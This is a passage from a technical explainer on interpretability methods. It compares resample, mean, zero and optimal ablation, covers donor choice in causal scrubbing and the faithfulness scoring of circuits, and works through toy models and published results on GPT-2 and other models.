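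Matching on $t$ tests the hypothesis that the model needs only $t$ from $A$, which seems plausible because the rest of the model already has $s$. Half of the donors that match on $t$ have the other $s$, and each of those creates a conflict that gives a loss of 1.39. The average loss rises from 0.03 to 0.71, so the experimenter rejects the hypothesis.

The rejection is correct, since the loss did change, but it doesn't show that $A$ supplies something the model can't get elsewhere. $A$'s copy of $s$ adds no information, though the model works only when the two copies agree.

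A stricter match doesn't help in this model. Matching on both $s$ and $t$ would remove the conflict, but the donor's activation would then be identical to the original, so swapping it in would test nothing. In a real model, the activation would also vary with other properties, so matching on both bits could still test whether those matter.

**Averaging the outputs.** With donors matched on $s$, each individual prediction is confident, and half of them are wrong. Averaging the predictions before scoring gives the right token and the token with the other $t$ a probability of 0.49 each, so the loss is $-\ln 0.49 \approx 0.71$. This is almost exactly the loss from removing the information about $t$, because the donors' opposite effects cancel.

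Averaging the outputs removes less of the second form. With marginal donors, the averaged output gives the right token a probability of 0.37, for a loss of 0.99. The donors that disagree on $s$ put half of their probability on tokens the model could otherwise have ruled out, and no other donor offsets that.

Two of the averages are 0.71, but for opposite reasons. Donors matched on $t$ always supply the right $t$, so nothing is missing and the whole rise comes from conflict. When the experimenter matches on $s$ and averages the outputs, there is no conflict, and the whole rise comes from $t$ being missing entirely.

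The size of the gap also depends on the model's confidence. Suppose the model put 0.9997 on its preferred token and 0.0001 on each of the others. Matching on $s$ would then give a loss of 4.61 instead of 2.32, although the swap would still remove one bit and pure deletion would still give a loss of 0.69. A component in a more confident model can therefore have a larger resample gap without carrying more information.

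### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson want to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible. They ask how well the model could have done on the task without component $A$, and answer by replacing its activation with the constant that harms the model least:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_X\,[L(M_A(X, a), M(X))]$$

The resulting loss gap is $\Delta_{\text{opt}}$. No total ablation, including marginal resampling, can give a smaller one. To see why, let $g(a)$ be the average loss over recipients when $A$ is fixed at $a$. A total ablation inserts a value that is independent of the recipient, so its average loss is the average of $g$ over the values it inserts. The minimum of $g$ can't exceed that average:

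$$\Delta_{\text{opt}} = g(a^*) \le \mathbb{E}\,[g(A(X'))] = \Delta_{\text{resample}}$$

The proof assumes independence, which matched donors violate. In the two-bit model, fixing $A$ at any of its four ordinary values raises the loss by 1.85, while donors matched on $t$ raise it by only 0.71.

There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the component's mean and improve it by gradient descent. They did this for all 156 attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on the IOI task, measuring the loss gap as a KL divergence from the original output.

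| Replacement | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Marginal resampling | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Counterfactual pair | 0.0296 | 88.9% |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% |

For the median component, a well-chosen constant does less than a fifth of the damage that random donors do. The ratio of the averages is even lower, at about 6%, so the excess damage from random donors must be proportionally larger in components with large resample gaps, which are the ones a researcher is most likely to write about.

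Some excess is unavoidable even without any of the effects described above. If the output depended linearly on the activation and damage were the squared change in output, the mean would be the best constant and a random donor would do exactly twice as much damage. The optimal gap would be 50% of the resample gap and equal to the mean gap. For small changes, KL divergence behaves much like a squared change, so these figures are a rough guide to what the doubling alone can explain. The measured 17.7% and 33.0% are far below them. (Some of the excess under resampling also comes from the mismatched sentence templates described earlier.)

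The difference persists in whole circuits. Li and Janson searched for IOI circuits of various sizes, optimising each search for one way of replacing the edges outside the circuit. For circuits with 1,000 of the model's 32,491 edges, the loss with optimal constants was 88% lower than with resampling, 62% lower than with means and 32% lower than with counterfactual pairs.

The comparison with counterfactual pairs is the most informative, because paired donors do more damage than constants even though they remove less information. In their conference slides, Li and Janson take this as evidence that most of the loss comes from spoofing.

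They also reconsidered the circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand. With the other replacements, their search found IOI circuits with fewer edges and 84% to 85% lower loss than the hand-made one. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size as the hand-made one had only 29% lower loss. If the earlier researchers found the important parts, the large losses of their circuits under other methods were probably due to spoofing. This argument is indirect because it depends on the hand-made circuit being nearly right.

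In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) propose a similar division of the damage from ablating a neuron into lost information, which is the same whichever constant replaces the activation, and noise, which grows with the replacement's distance from the neuron's usual value. They tested peak ablation, which replaces activations with each neuron's most common value. With half of the attention neurons in OPT 1.3B replaced, the loss rose from 2.24 to 2.93 with peak values, 3.09 with means and 3.19 with zeros. Their three versions of resampling raised it to between 4.26 and 4.89.

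Those resampling results probably overstate the problem. The donors were random characters, random tokens and model-generated text, and no sensible reference set would contain the first two. Resampling was also not always the worst method. With 90% of the attention neurons in RoBERTa replaced, random-token donors gave a lower loss than any of the constants.

### Where optimal ablation falls short

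Li and Janson acknowledge that they have no precise definition of a component's importance, and that there may be no rigorous way to identify one correct measure. They also note that optimal ablation reduces spoofing without eliminating it. If a component always conveys strong and exact information, there may be no value that can replace its output without favoring any answer in the later layers. The two-bit model has this problem unless $A$ can take some unusual value that has a neutral effect on the rest of the model.

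A more serious limit is that the optimal constant may activate mechanisms the model wasn't using. Gradient descent adjusts the constant to minimize loss, which it can do by making another part of the model take over for the ablated component. Li and Janson think this is unlikely on complex tasks, because a model with many dormant mechanisms would be wasting capacity. But the backup heads in GPT-2 small, and the compensation that McGrath and colleagues found, show that it can happen. So $\Delta_{\text{opt}}$ can understate how much the model relies on a component in an ordinary run. An experimenter can check for this by comparing the other components' contributions with and without the constant.

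Like the mean, an optimal constant can preserve what all the inputs have in common, and it may help the model more because it is fitted to the task.

*MIB* (2025), a later benchmark for interpretability methods, did not find the same advantage. It reports that circuits found with counterfactual donors did better than those found with means or optimal constants, which scored about the same as each other. However, *MIB* used a simplified version of optimal ablation. To save computation, it fitted the constants separately instead of learning them together with the circuit, then used them in a search that approximates each edge's effect.

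Practice in 2026 still varies. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses zeros in its main experiments and repeats them with means.

### Evidence or distortion?

Redwood's researchers treat the extra loss from resampling as evidence that variation in the component's output matters, while Li and Janson treat most of it as distortion.

An example in *Causal scrubbing* helps explain Redwood's view. A single neuron stores two variables, so each adds noise to the model's use of the other. The experimenter replaces this noise with noise from other random inputs. The average loss should stay about the same, because there is as much interference as before, though on different inputs. The loss would rise if the model had been compensating for the original noise elsewhere, because the compensation would no longer match the noise. So when resampling raises the loss, the component's variation must have been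 coordinated with something, such as the right answer or another component. Replacing the noise with its mean could hide this, because removing noise can by itself improve the model's predictions.

In the two-bit model, $A$'s copy of $s$ is coordinated with the copy in the rest of the model. The explanation "$A$ supplies $t$ and the rest supplies $s$" leaves out this coordination. Using donors matched on $t$ reveals the omission by raising the loss by 0.68 nats, and Redwood is right to treat that increase as evidence against the explanation.

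But the model would do about 0.66 nats worse without the information in $A$, while the marginal resample gap is 1.82 nats. Li and Janson are right that the marginal gap doesn't measure the effect of losing that information.

The two positions are compatible because they concern different uses of the gap. A test of a null hypothesis only requires the gap to be zero when the hypothesis is true, and the gap's size otherwise need not mean anything. If the gap is used to measure importance, its size has to be meaningful, because people will use it to rank components and compare models.

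*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a version of this point for an idealised model. In that model, one quantity determines whether a donor's activation can flip a decision, and another determines whether removing the component can. Neither quantity bounds the other without further assumptions.

Replacing a component's output with a donor's can flip an answer that no single removal would change. Suppose three components each add 2 to the margin of the right answer and everything else subtracts 3, so the margin is 3. Removing one of the three leaves a margin of 1, and the answer stays the same. Replacing its 2 with a donor's −2 leaves a margin of −1, and the answer flips.

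The two ablations disagree when some constant is harmless but random donors do damage, as with the module M2 in Redwood's dropout example. Li and Janson propose using $\Delta_{\text{opt}} \approx 0$ to validate the hypothesis that a component provides no information relevant to the task. M2 would pass that test, although the model relies on it in an ordinary run.

Li and Janson also suggest a way to test more specific claims with constants. If a component's only relevant output is which of $k$ classes the input belongs to, then $k$ well-chosen constants should be able to replace all of its activations. They fit the constants by minimising

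$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{j \in \{1,\dots,k\}} L(M_A(X, a_j), Y)\right]$$

This resembles matched sampling with one representative value per class, and it should cause less spoofing because each constant can be chosen to fit many inputs. It is also more lenient, because the procedure picks the best constant for each input after seeing the correct answer $Y$, and that choice can supply up to $\log_2 k$ bits about the answer. Assigning the constants by a predicate stated in advance would prevent this leak.

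One of Miller's co-authors objects that resampling biases the model toward a particular corrupt output. This describes a single donor well, but many donors push the model toward different answers. As in the two-bit model, averaging the predictions cancels these biases, while averaging the losses doesn't. If all the donors have the same answer, even averaging the predictions doesn't remove the bias.

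The choice of replacement values can affect a study's findings as well as the size of its gaps. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* looked for circuits specialised for common or rare tokens in a copying task. Under resampling, edges found only for one frequency band improved accuracy on that band by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more than on others, and the difference was significant in all five models. With zeros, the difference was at most 1.2 points, and at most 0.1 in three of the models. With means, it was not significant in any model.

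The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations, not from real specialisation. However, replacing activations with zeros reduced the circuits' accuracy to below 0.4% in the three largest models, which left hardly any room for an advantage to appear. The result from replacing them with means is better evidence, although the shared core to which the experimenters added the edges also had near-zero accuracy in that test.

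### Recognising a pull toward the donor's answer

An experimenter can usually tell these effects apart from the same runs that produced the loss gap.

**Track the probability of the donor's answer.** Record it before and after the swap, leaving out the donors whose answer is the same as the recipient's. The two-bit model gives these patterns:

| | Right token | Token with the other $t$ | Each remaining token |
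|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Information about $t$ missing | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Donor with the same $s$ and the other $t$ | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Donor with the other $s$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Pure deletion also raises the probability of the donor's answer, from 0.01 to 0.49, so a rise alone is not enough to show spoofing. In the first form of spoofing, the donor's answer rises well above the other plausible answers. In the second, probability may also spread to answers that the rest of the model had enough information to rule out.

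On IOI, one could compare how much swapping head 9.9 raises the donor's name, "Anna", and a name that appears in neither sentence, "Kate". If "Anna" rises much more, the swap is carrying over the donor's answer. If both rise by a similar amount, the model's prediction has probably just become less certain.

The model may also give a mixed answer. When donor 01's activation replaces recipient 00's, the model gives the donor's answer. But if the model ignored $A$'s copy of $s$, donor 11 would also make it answer 01, which is right for neither input. So it is worth recording the answer implied by combining the recipient with the one property the component supposedly carries.

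**Plotting the losses by donor can show clusters that are not visible in the average.** Pure deletion in the two-bit model would give every swap a loss of about 0.7. Donors matched on $s$ instead give a loss of either 0.03 or 4.61, with an average of 2.32. Two clusters like these suggest that donors are switching the model between answers.

Averaging the losses by donor can hide the clusters. In the grid above, every donor and every recipient has the same average loss, 1.85, so all the variation comes from how they are paired. Plotting individual pairs, sorted by the recipient's answer and the donor's, makes the clusters visible. If one donor does more damage than the others to nearly every recipient, the more likely problem is an unusual donor.

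**Compare the logit difference with the KL divergence.** The logit difference compares two chosen answers, while KL divergence from the original output takes in the whole distribution. The following averages use the logit difference between the right token and the token with the other $t$:

| Replacement | Average logit difference | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| No swap | 4.57 | 0 |
| Information about $t$ missing | 0 | 0.62 |
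| Marginal donors | 0 | 1.71 |
| Donors matched on $s$ | 0 | 2.20 |
| Donors matched on $t$ | 2.29 | 0.61 |

The average logit difference falls to zero in three of these cases, so it can't distinguish an uncertain model from one that is confidently right half the time and confidently wrong the other half. KL divergence can, but unlike the logit difference, it can't distinguish the missing $t$ from donors matched on $t$.

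The logit difference can also miss a pull toward a third answer. Suppose a model gives "Mary" 0.60, "John" 0.03 and "Anna" 0.01, and the rest of its probability to other words. After the swap, "Anna" has 0.67 and every other probability is a third of what it was. "Mary" is still 20 times as likely as "John", so the logit difference hasn't changed, but the KL divergence is 1.05 nats.

Researchers can check whether a neuron's activations have several peaks by plotting how often it takes each value. Pochinkov and colleagues did this for attention neurons and found that most had a single peak near zero, but a minority did not. One neuron in RoBERTa had two peaks, neither at zero. When a neuron has several peaks, a random donor's value usually falls on one of them. If the recipient's value is on a different peak, the swap may switch the model to another answer.

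For a component with many dimensions, the experimenter can plot the activation along a single direction, such as the difference between its averages for two answers. If there are two peaks, the next step is to separate the swaps that stay on the same peak from those that cross to the other. Suppose a fraction $p$ of inputs fall on one peak, and crossing does the same damage in both directions. Then

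$$\Delta = 2p(1-p)\,\Delta_{\text{cross}} + (1 - 2p(1-p))\,\Delta_{\text{same}}$$

If crossing adds 4 nats and staying adds none, the gap is 2 nats when the peaks are equally common and 0.38 nats when one contains only 5% of inputs. The component works the same way in both cases, and only the composition of the reference set differs. Reporting $\Delta_{\text{cross}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{same}}$ separately avoids this dependence.

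A donor can push the model toward its own answer even when the distribution has a single peak. For example, the outputs of a head that copies any of several hundred names may form no visible clusters along any one direction, but each donor can push the model toward its own name.

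## One shared donor or separate donors for several components

An experimenter who replaces several components at once can take all the replacements from one donor or use a separate donor for each component. A shared donor pushes all the components toward the same answer, while separate donors push in different directions but can give the model combinations of activations that no single input produces.

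### Four unimportant activations

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* illustrates the choice with a small network in which components R and S feed into V, and X and Y feed into Z. The hypothesis is that V and Z matter to the behaviour and the other four don't. Redwood's researchers consider it reasonable to use one, two or four donors, but they point out that each choice tests a slightly different hypothesis.

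| Donors | What the hypothesis claims | Combinations with 100 possible donors |
|---|---|---|
| One for all four | The model needs nothing specific to the recipient from R, S, X and Y, provided that all four activations come from the same input | 100 |
| One for R and S, another for X and Y | This holds even if V and Z receive activations from different inputs | 10,000 |
| One for each | This holds even if R and S, or X and Y, come from different inputs | 100 million |

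Suppose each of the four carries a copy of the same bit, such as whether the text is in English. The model doesn't need the bit's value, but V malfunctions when R's copy differs from S's. With one or two donors, R and S always agree, so the loss stays the same. With four donors, they sometimes disagree (half the time if the two values are equally common), so the loss rises. If V and Z instead pass their copies on to a component that compares them, two donors are enough to raise the loss.

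Separate draws can select the same input, so two or four donors allow every combination that one donor allows. The four-donor hypothesis permits the most swaps and is therefore the strongest claim. A model can pass with a shared donor and fail with separate ones because it relies on the components being consistent with each other, even though it doesn't need any information they carry about the recipient.

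### Redwood's default

By default, causal scrubbing uses one donor for all the unimportant inputs to a node. R and S therefore share a donor, and X and Y share another. An experimenter can also write the hypothesis so that all the unimportant inputs in the model share one donor.

The appendix gives two reasons for not drawing a separate donor for every node. The first is that this rule is ambiguous, because the same network can be divided into nodes in many ways. One could treat an attention layer with 12 heads as one node or as 12 without changing what it computes. The rule would require one donor in the first case and 12 in the second.

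The second reason is that researchers rarely intend such a strong claim. Redwood's researchers want the scrubbed model's inputs to be "somewhat reasonable", with some of the correlations they have in training, though they aren't sure which ones matter. If every node had its own donor, they would immediately have to add claims about which nodes need to share one, to keep the loss from becoming very high.

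The first problem still partly applies to the default. If someone redrew the network with V and Z as a single node, R, S, X and Y would all feed that node and share a donor. A description of the experiment therefore has to include the graph as well as the sampling rule.

### The maximum-entropy theorem on a small graph

Causal scrubbing chooses the components' inputs so that the properties named in the hypothesis occur in their usual combinations. According to the maximum-entropy theorem, the algorithm uses the joint distribution of inputs with the highest entropy among those that meet this condition.

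For example, suppose component D receives the subject's number from A and the sentence's tense from B. In the reference set, 40% of sentences are singular and present, 40% are plural and past, and the other two combinations make up 10% each. Half the sentences of each kind are about cooking and half are about sport, but the hypothesis doesn't mention the topic. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat all sentences with the same number, tense and topic as one input, which leaves eight inputs.

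| Donors for A and B | D receives "singular, present" or "plural, past" | A and B have the same topic | Entropy of the two draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| One donor for both | 80% | 100% | 2.72 bits |
| Causal scrubbing | 80% | 50% | 5.17 bits |
| Two independent donors | 50% | 50% | 5.44 bits |

Two independent donors would violate the condition, because D would receive a singular subject with the past tense 25% of the time instead of 10%. One shared donor and causal scrubbing both satisfy it, and causal scrubbing has the higher entropy. Causal scrubbing keeps the correlation between number and tense because D uses both under the hypothesis, but it removes the agreement on topic because nothing in the hypothesis implies that this agreement matters.

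Writing $X_A$ and $X_B$ for the two donors and $X$ for an ordinary input, the entropy is

$$H(X_A, X_B) = 2H(X) - I(\text{number};\ \text{tense})$$

Two independent draws would have a joint entropy of $2H(X)$. The entropy under causal scrubbing is 0.28 bits lower, which equals the mutual information between number and tense.

The proof works backwards from the output. The algorithm chooses a node's inputs using only the value the node is supposed to produce, so given that value, the choice is independent of everything else drawn so far. Any dependence would lower the entropy.

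Comparing the first two rows can reveal a gap in a hypothesis. If the model performs well when both components share a donor but badly under causal scrubbing, it probably relies on A and B carrying consistent information about something the hypothesis leaves out.

The theorem doesn't determine whether R and S should share a donor. If the experimenter merges them into one node, as Redwood's default does, they receive the same input and keep all their usual correlations. If they remain separate nodes and the hypothesis places no constraints on them, maximum entropy makes them independent.

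### Replacing everything outside a circuit

The choice between shared and separate donors has its largest effect in tests of whether a circuit is sufficient, because these tests replace most of the network's activations. The usual procedure, as in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), is to take all the replacements in a run from one donor. Most of the network then has activations that consistently reflect the donor, and the circuit has to produce the right answer for the recipient despite them.

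To see how much this can matter, suppose there are two equally common answers. The circuit adds 6 to the margin of the recipient's answer, and each of nine components outside the circuit adds 1 to the margin of its donor's answer.

- With one shared donor, all nine components push the same way. Half of the donors have the other answer, which leaves a margin of 6 − 9 = −3, so the model is wrong half the time.
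- With nine separate donors, the model is wrong only if at least eight of them have the other answer. The probability of this is 10/512, or about 2%.
- With mean ablation, the nine contributions average out to zero. The margin is always 6, and the model is always right.

Separate donors test the stronger claim but do much less damage here, because combinations in which nearly all of them oppose the circuit are rare. The number of swaps a hypothesis permits therefore doesn't determine the average loss. If the experimenter always chose donors with the other answer, the margin would be −3 under all three methods.

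*MIB* uses opposition of this kind deliberately. It describes activation patching in its circuit track as pushing the model toward the opposite of its natural answer, and a circuit succeeds if the prediction changes little. Its faithfulness score is

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference between the recipient's answer and the donor's, $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced.

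The meaning of a faithfulness score depends on the donor. Suppose the model prefers the right answer by 4 logits on both the original input and the donor, and the donor's right answer is the original's wrong one. With one shared donor, replacing everything is the same as running the model on that donor, so $m(M) = 4$ and $m(\varnothing) = -4$. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.5 then has a logit difference of zero and favors neither answer. If mean ablation of the whole model gave $m(\varnothing) = 0$, a circuit with the same score would favor the right answer by 2 logits.

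### How much circuit scores depend on the ablation

Miller and colleagues measured how such choices affect the scores of published circuits. They compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then retested three circuits: the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, the docstring circuit in a four-layer attention-only model, and a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls which sport an athlete plays.

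Researchers can replace either nodes or edges. Replacing a node changes what every later component receives from it, while replacing an edge changes what only one later component receives. With edge replacement, a head can therefore send its real output to one part of the model and a donor's output to another.

The IOI circuit's published score of 87% came from replacing nodes with means at the token positions outside those the circuit specifies. Miller and colleagues changed these settings and found that:

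- replacing edges instead of nodes gave substantially higher scores;
- resampling gave lower scores than means, with p = 0.00001 for nodes but no significant difference for edges;
- replacing activations at every position gave lower scores than keeping the circuit's specified positions intact.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges and positions, so replacing edges at specific positions is the closest test of their claim. In this test, the circuit's median score was well over 100%, which means it typically favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. This counts against the circuit as an account of the model, since it may leave out something that normally weakens the preference. Scores were consistently higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence.

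The docstring circuit performed much better when edges were mean-ablated than when they were resampled. The researchers who found the circuit had resampled nodes, so Miller and colleagues suggest that those researchers might have trusted it much less if they had resampled edges, and more if they had mean-ablated them.

The discoverers had also worked in the opposite direction, running the model on the altered prompt and inserting the circuit's activations from the original. This differs from running the original prompt and replacing everything else, because each inserted activation also reaches later components through connections outside the circuit. Information about the original prompt can therefore take routes that the circuit's description excludes.

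In the sports task, each donor names an athlete from a different sport. Guessing among the three possible sports would be right 33% of the time, and mean-ablating the whole model gave roughly that accuracy. Resampling either the whole model or everything outside the circuit gave 0%. Losing information alone would have reduced accuracy only to chance, so the donor must have supplied a wrong answer that the circuit couldn't overcome. The result doesn't refute the original study, which was looking for where the model recalls the fact and didn't claim to have found the complete circuit.

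Miller and colleagues then studied two tiny transformers built with the Tracr compiler, whose algorithms are known. One calculates, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same in every input, so resampling leaves that information intact, while replacing the connection's values with zeros destroys it.

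Earlier researchers had included this connection in the correct circuit because the circuit needs it under zero ablation. They then gave lower scores to three search algorithms that missed it, all of which used or approximated resampling. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit by resampling and made all three algorithms work on edges, each recovered that circuit perfectly in both transformers.

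They conclude, "The task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." For IOI, they recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever decides that a name comes next, and mean ablation if it should only choose which name. *MIB* adds that the choice of donor also affects the task. If the donor has a random name in place of the original one, the circuit's task becomes choosing the right name over that random name, rather than simply producing the right name.

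### Consistency and specificity in larger models

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests circuits by removing them and leaving the rest of the model intact. It covers six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, in five models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each task, the researchers scored the model's components on each of 1,000 examples. The task's circuit consists of the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples.

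They then measured how much of each example's list the task circuit covers (consistency) and tested whether removing a task's circuit harms that task more than removing another task's circuit does (specificity). They ran the whole analysis twice, once with attention heads and MLP blocks and once with individual MLP neurons. The results below use the first of their two scoring methods.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
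|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's list covered by the task circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit, with zeros | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| The same, with means | 1.6 points | 36.1 points |

So the circuits of heads and MLP blocks are stable across examples but barely specific to their tasks. Different tasks mostly share the same MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks.

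The robustness check with means gave results similar to those with zeros. For heads and MLP blocks, the accuracy drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. The means came from altered prompts for the task under test, so they preserved much of what those prompts have in common. If specificity was low only because zeros destroyed general processing that every task needs, using means should have raised it considerably.

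The findings hold for zero and mean ablation, but the check doesn't include resampling. Zeros and means remove a circuit's contribution without supplying the activations of any particular prompt. A paired donor would give the whole circuit activations from a prompt with a different answer. This swap would actively favour that other answer, and could affect a task's own circuit differently from another task's.

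Paired prompts affect which components enter the circuits. Both scoring methods multiply a gradient by the difference between a component's activations on the original and altered prompts, so a component with the same activations on both scores zero, even if the task depends on it. For IOI, the altered prompt swaps the two names. For addition, it is a different problem from the same batch.

### Donor rules in recent benchmarks

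Several recent evaluations specify the donor in advance. *MIB* assigns each input a fixed counterfactual and measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. The competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) used this benchmark. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), every edge outside the circuit takes its activation from an altered prompt that lines up with the original token by token but has a different answer. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) evaluates each circuit together with a "patching setting" that specifies what to replace and how to obtain the replacements.

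Other work still uses means. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces everything outside its circuits with averages over a dataset. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) also validates with means, and reports that even one of causal scrubbing's two conditions was much harder to satisfy in early tests. It also argues that paired donors miss necessary components whose activations don't change within a pair. As a partial remedy, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest confirming a circuit by replacing all the other components, using a wide range of prompts that varies everything the circuit is supposed to compute.

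A fixed donor rule also doesn't determine which connections stay intact. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared keeping only the circuit's own edges with keeping every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one outgoing edge in the circuit. Keeping the additional edges raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. On IOI, Miller and colleagues instead found higher scores when they kept only the circuit's own edges. The difference may be due to the measure, since cutting extra connections can raise the logit difference above the full model's, while accuracy can't exceed 100%.

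Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether these tests identify the better of two circuits of equal size. They ran each recipient with three donors in turn, using the same donors for every circuit so that none could score well because its donors were easier. They ranked the circuits by the KL divergence between each circuit's output and the full model's, then compared this ranking with how well each circuit did on 100 new prompts, usually measured by how often it gave the model's answer.

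For circuits that automated methods found in pretrained language models, the worse circuit ranked higher in 18.0% of pairs with resampling, 27.6% with means and 41.2% with zeros. This comparison is biased toward resampling, because the experimenters also used resampling to decide which circuit was better. Many of the errors were also small. When the worse circuit ranked higher under resampling, it was worse by an average of 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points, depending on the search method, and one prompt out of 100 equals one point.

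Some errors were larger in a separate experiment, in which Geng and colleagues randomly edited published circuits while keeping their size constant. Of the 2,879 pairs that the resampling score ranked wrongly, 333 differed by at least five points.

They attribute the errors partly to the replaced activations, which change the conditions under which the circuit operates. To test this, they selected 100 pairs that the score had ranked wrongly on two separate sets of prompts. For each pair, they tried up to 50 selections of connections outside the circuits, restoring the recipient's own activations on those connections. In 96 pairs, including 49 of the 50 whose replacements came from donors, at least one selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

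An activation that is normal in the donor's own run can therefore still disrupt a circuit processing another input. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the restored activations may also have supplied information the circuit couldn't compute itself. The corrections show that the surrounding activations affect which circuit scores higher, but they don't identify which circuit the model uses.

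## Checking whether the model could produce the swapped state

McGrath and colleagues describe resampling as probably the most principled kind of ablation, because every replacement is a naturally occurring activation. But there may be no input that produces the donor's value together with the rest of the recipient's state, as with the conflicting donors in the two-bit model.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose the activations of two neurons, over all inputs of some class, fill a disc of radius $r$. Measured from the centre, one input gives $(r, 0)$ and another gives $(0, r)$. Running the model on the second input with the first neuron's value taken from the first input gives $(r, r)$. This point is $\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, about 41% further out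 than the furthest state the class produces.

If the activations cover a disc evenly, about 9.5% of random swaps land outside the disc. Nearly every swap misses when the activations lie only on the rim, as in Redwood's ring example, even though each swapped value occurs separately on the ring.

Grant and colleagues also prove which shapes avoid the problem. If every possible swap stays inside the set of natural states, the set must contain every combination of values that the individual neurons take, because swapping in one value at a time can build any such combination. A rectangular grid of points has this property. Among convex shapes (those without dents or holes), only a box with sides parallel to the axes has it, which rules out balls, ellipsoids and tilted boxes. The same reasoning applies if we replace the two neurons with a head's output and the rest of the model's state.

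Even when every combination of activation values is possible, an independent swap can produce combinations that are rare in ordinary runs. Two normally distributed activations with a correlation of 0.9 can take any pair of values, but they usually lie close together. If each has a variance of 1, their difference has a variance of 0.2 in ordinary runs and 2 after an independent swap, so the typical distance between them more than triples.

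### Measurements on three related methods

Grant and colleagues measured how far three common interventions move activations away from their natural distribution, but none of them is a resample ablation with random donors.

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two conditions' average activations. They tested it in Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 100 contexts, at four token positions in each.
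- Sparse autoencoder reconstruction replaces an activation with the autoencoder's approximation of it. They compared 2,000 reconstructions from layer 25 of the same model with natural activations.
- Boundless DAS is a version of distributed alignment search, which learns the directions in activation space that carry a given variable. The experimenter then swaps the activation along those directions between two inputs. This is the closest of the three to resample ablation, and they compared 1,000 swapped activations with natural ones.

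The main measure was the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than a second set of natural activations was. This happened even with interventions that usually produce the intended behaviour, so getting the expected answer doesn't show that the model is in a normal state.

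Grant and colleagues add that divergence alone doesn't make a method invalid. We also can't infer from their measurements how far random donors would move the state, because that depends on the component and the reference set.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

An unnatural state is harmless if the change has no effect downstream. The simplest case is a layer that multiplies its input $h$ by a matrix $W$. If the swap adds a vector $v$ for which $Wv = 0$, the layer's output stays the same, because $W(h + v) = Wh$. For the rest of the model, the change is harmless if adding $v$ leaves the final output unchanged for every state in some chosen set.

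For example, suppose later layers use only the sign of component $B$, and $B$ tends to be large when component $A$ is large. The recipient has $A = 5$ and $B = 5$, and the donor has $A = 1$ and $B = 1$. Swapping in the donor's $B$ gives $A = 5$ and $B = 1$, which may never occur together. But $B$ is still positive, so the output doesn't change.

Whether a change is harmless depends on the claim being tested. If one row of $W$ is $(1, -1)$ and $v$ is $(1, 1)$, the two weights contribute 1 and −1, which cancel. The swap therefore matters for a claim about what each weight contributes, but not for one about the layer's total output. In slides for their 2026 conference talk, Grant and colleagues similarly distinguish finding "a" pathway that performs some computation from finding "the" pathway. An unnatural state can be good evidence for the first claim but poor evidence for the second.

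They call divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs of the relevant kind but affects the output after the intervention. Their example has four activations, $h_1$ to $h_4$, which feed three units:

$$u_1 = \max(0,\ 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5)$$
$$u_3 = \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

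The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural states. Grant and colleagues convert B states to class A by adding the difference between the class averages, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. The last two rows of the table show a resample ablation of $h_1$ in the same network.

| State | $(h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4)$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
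| A, first state | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second state | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first state | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second state | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first state, plus the mean difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second state, plus the mean difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
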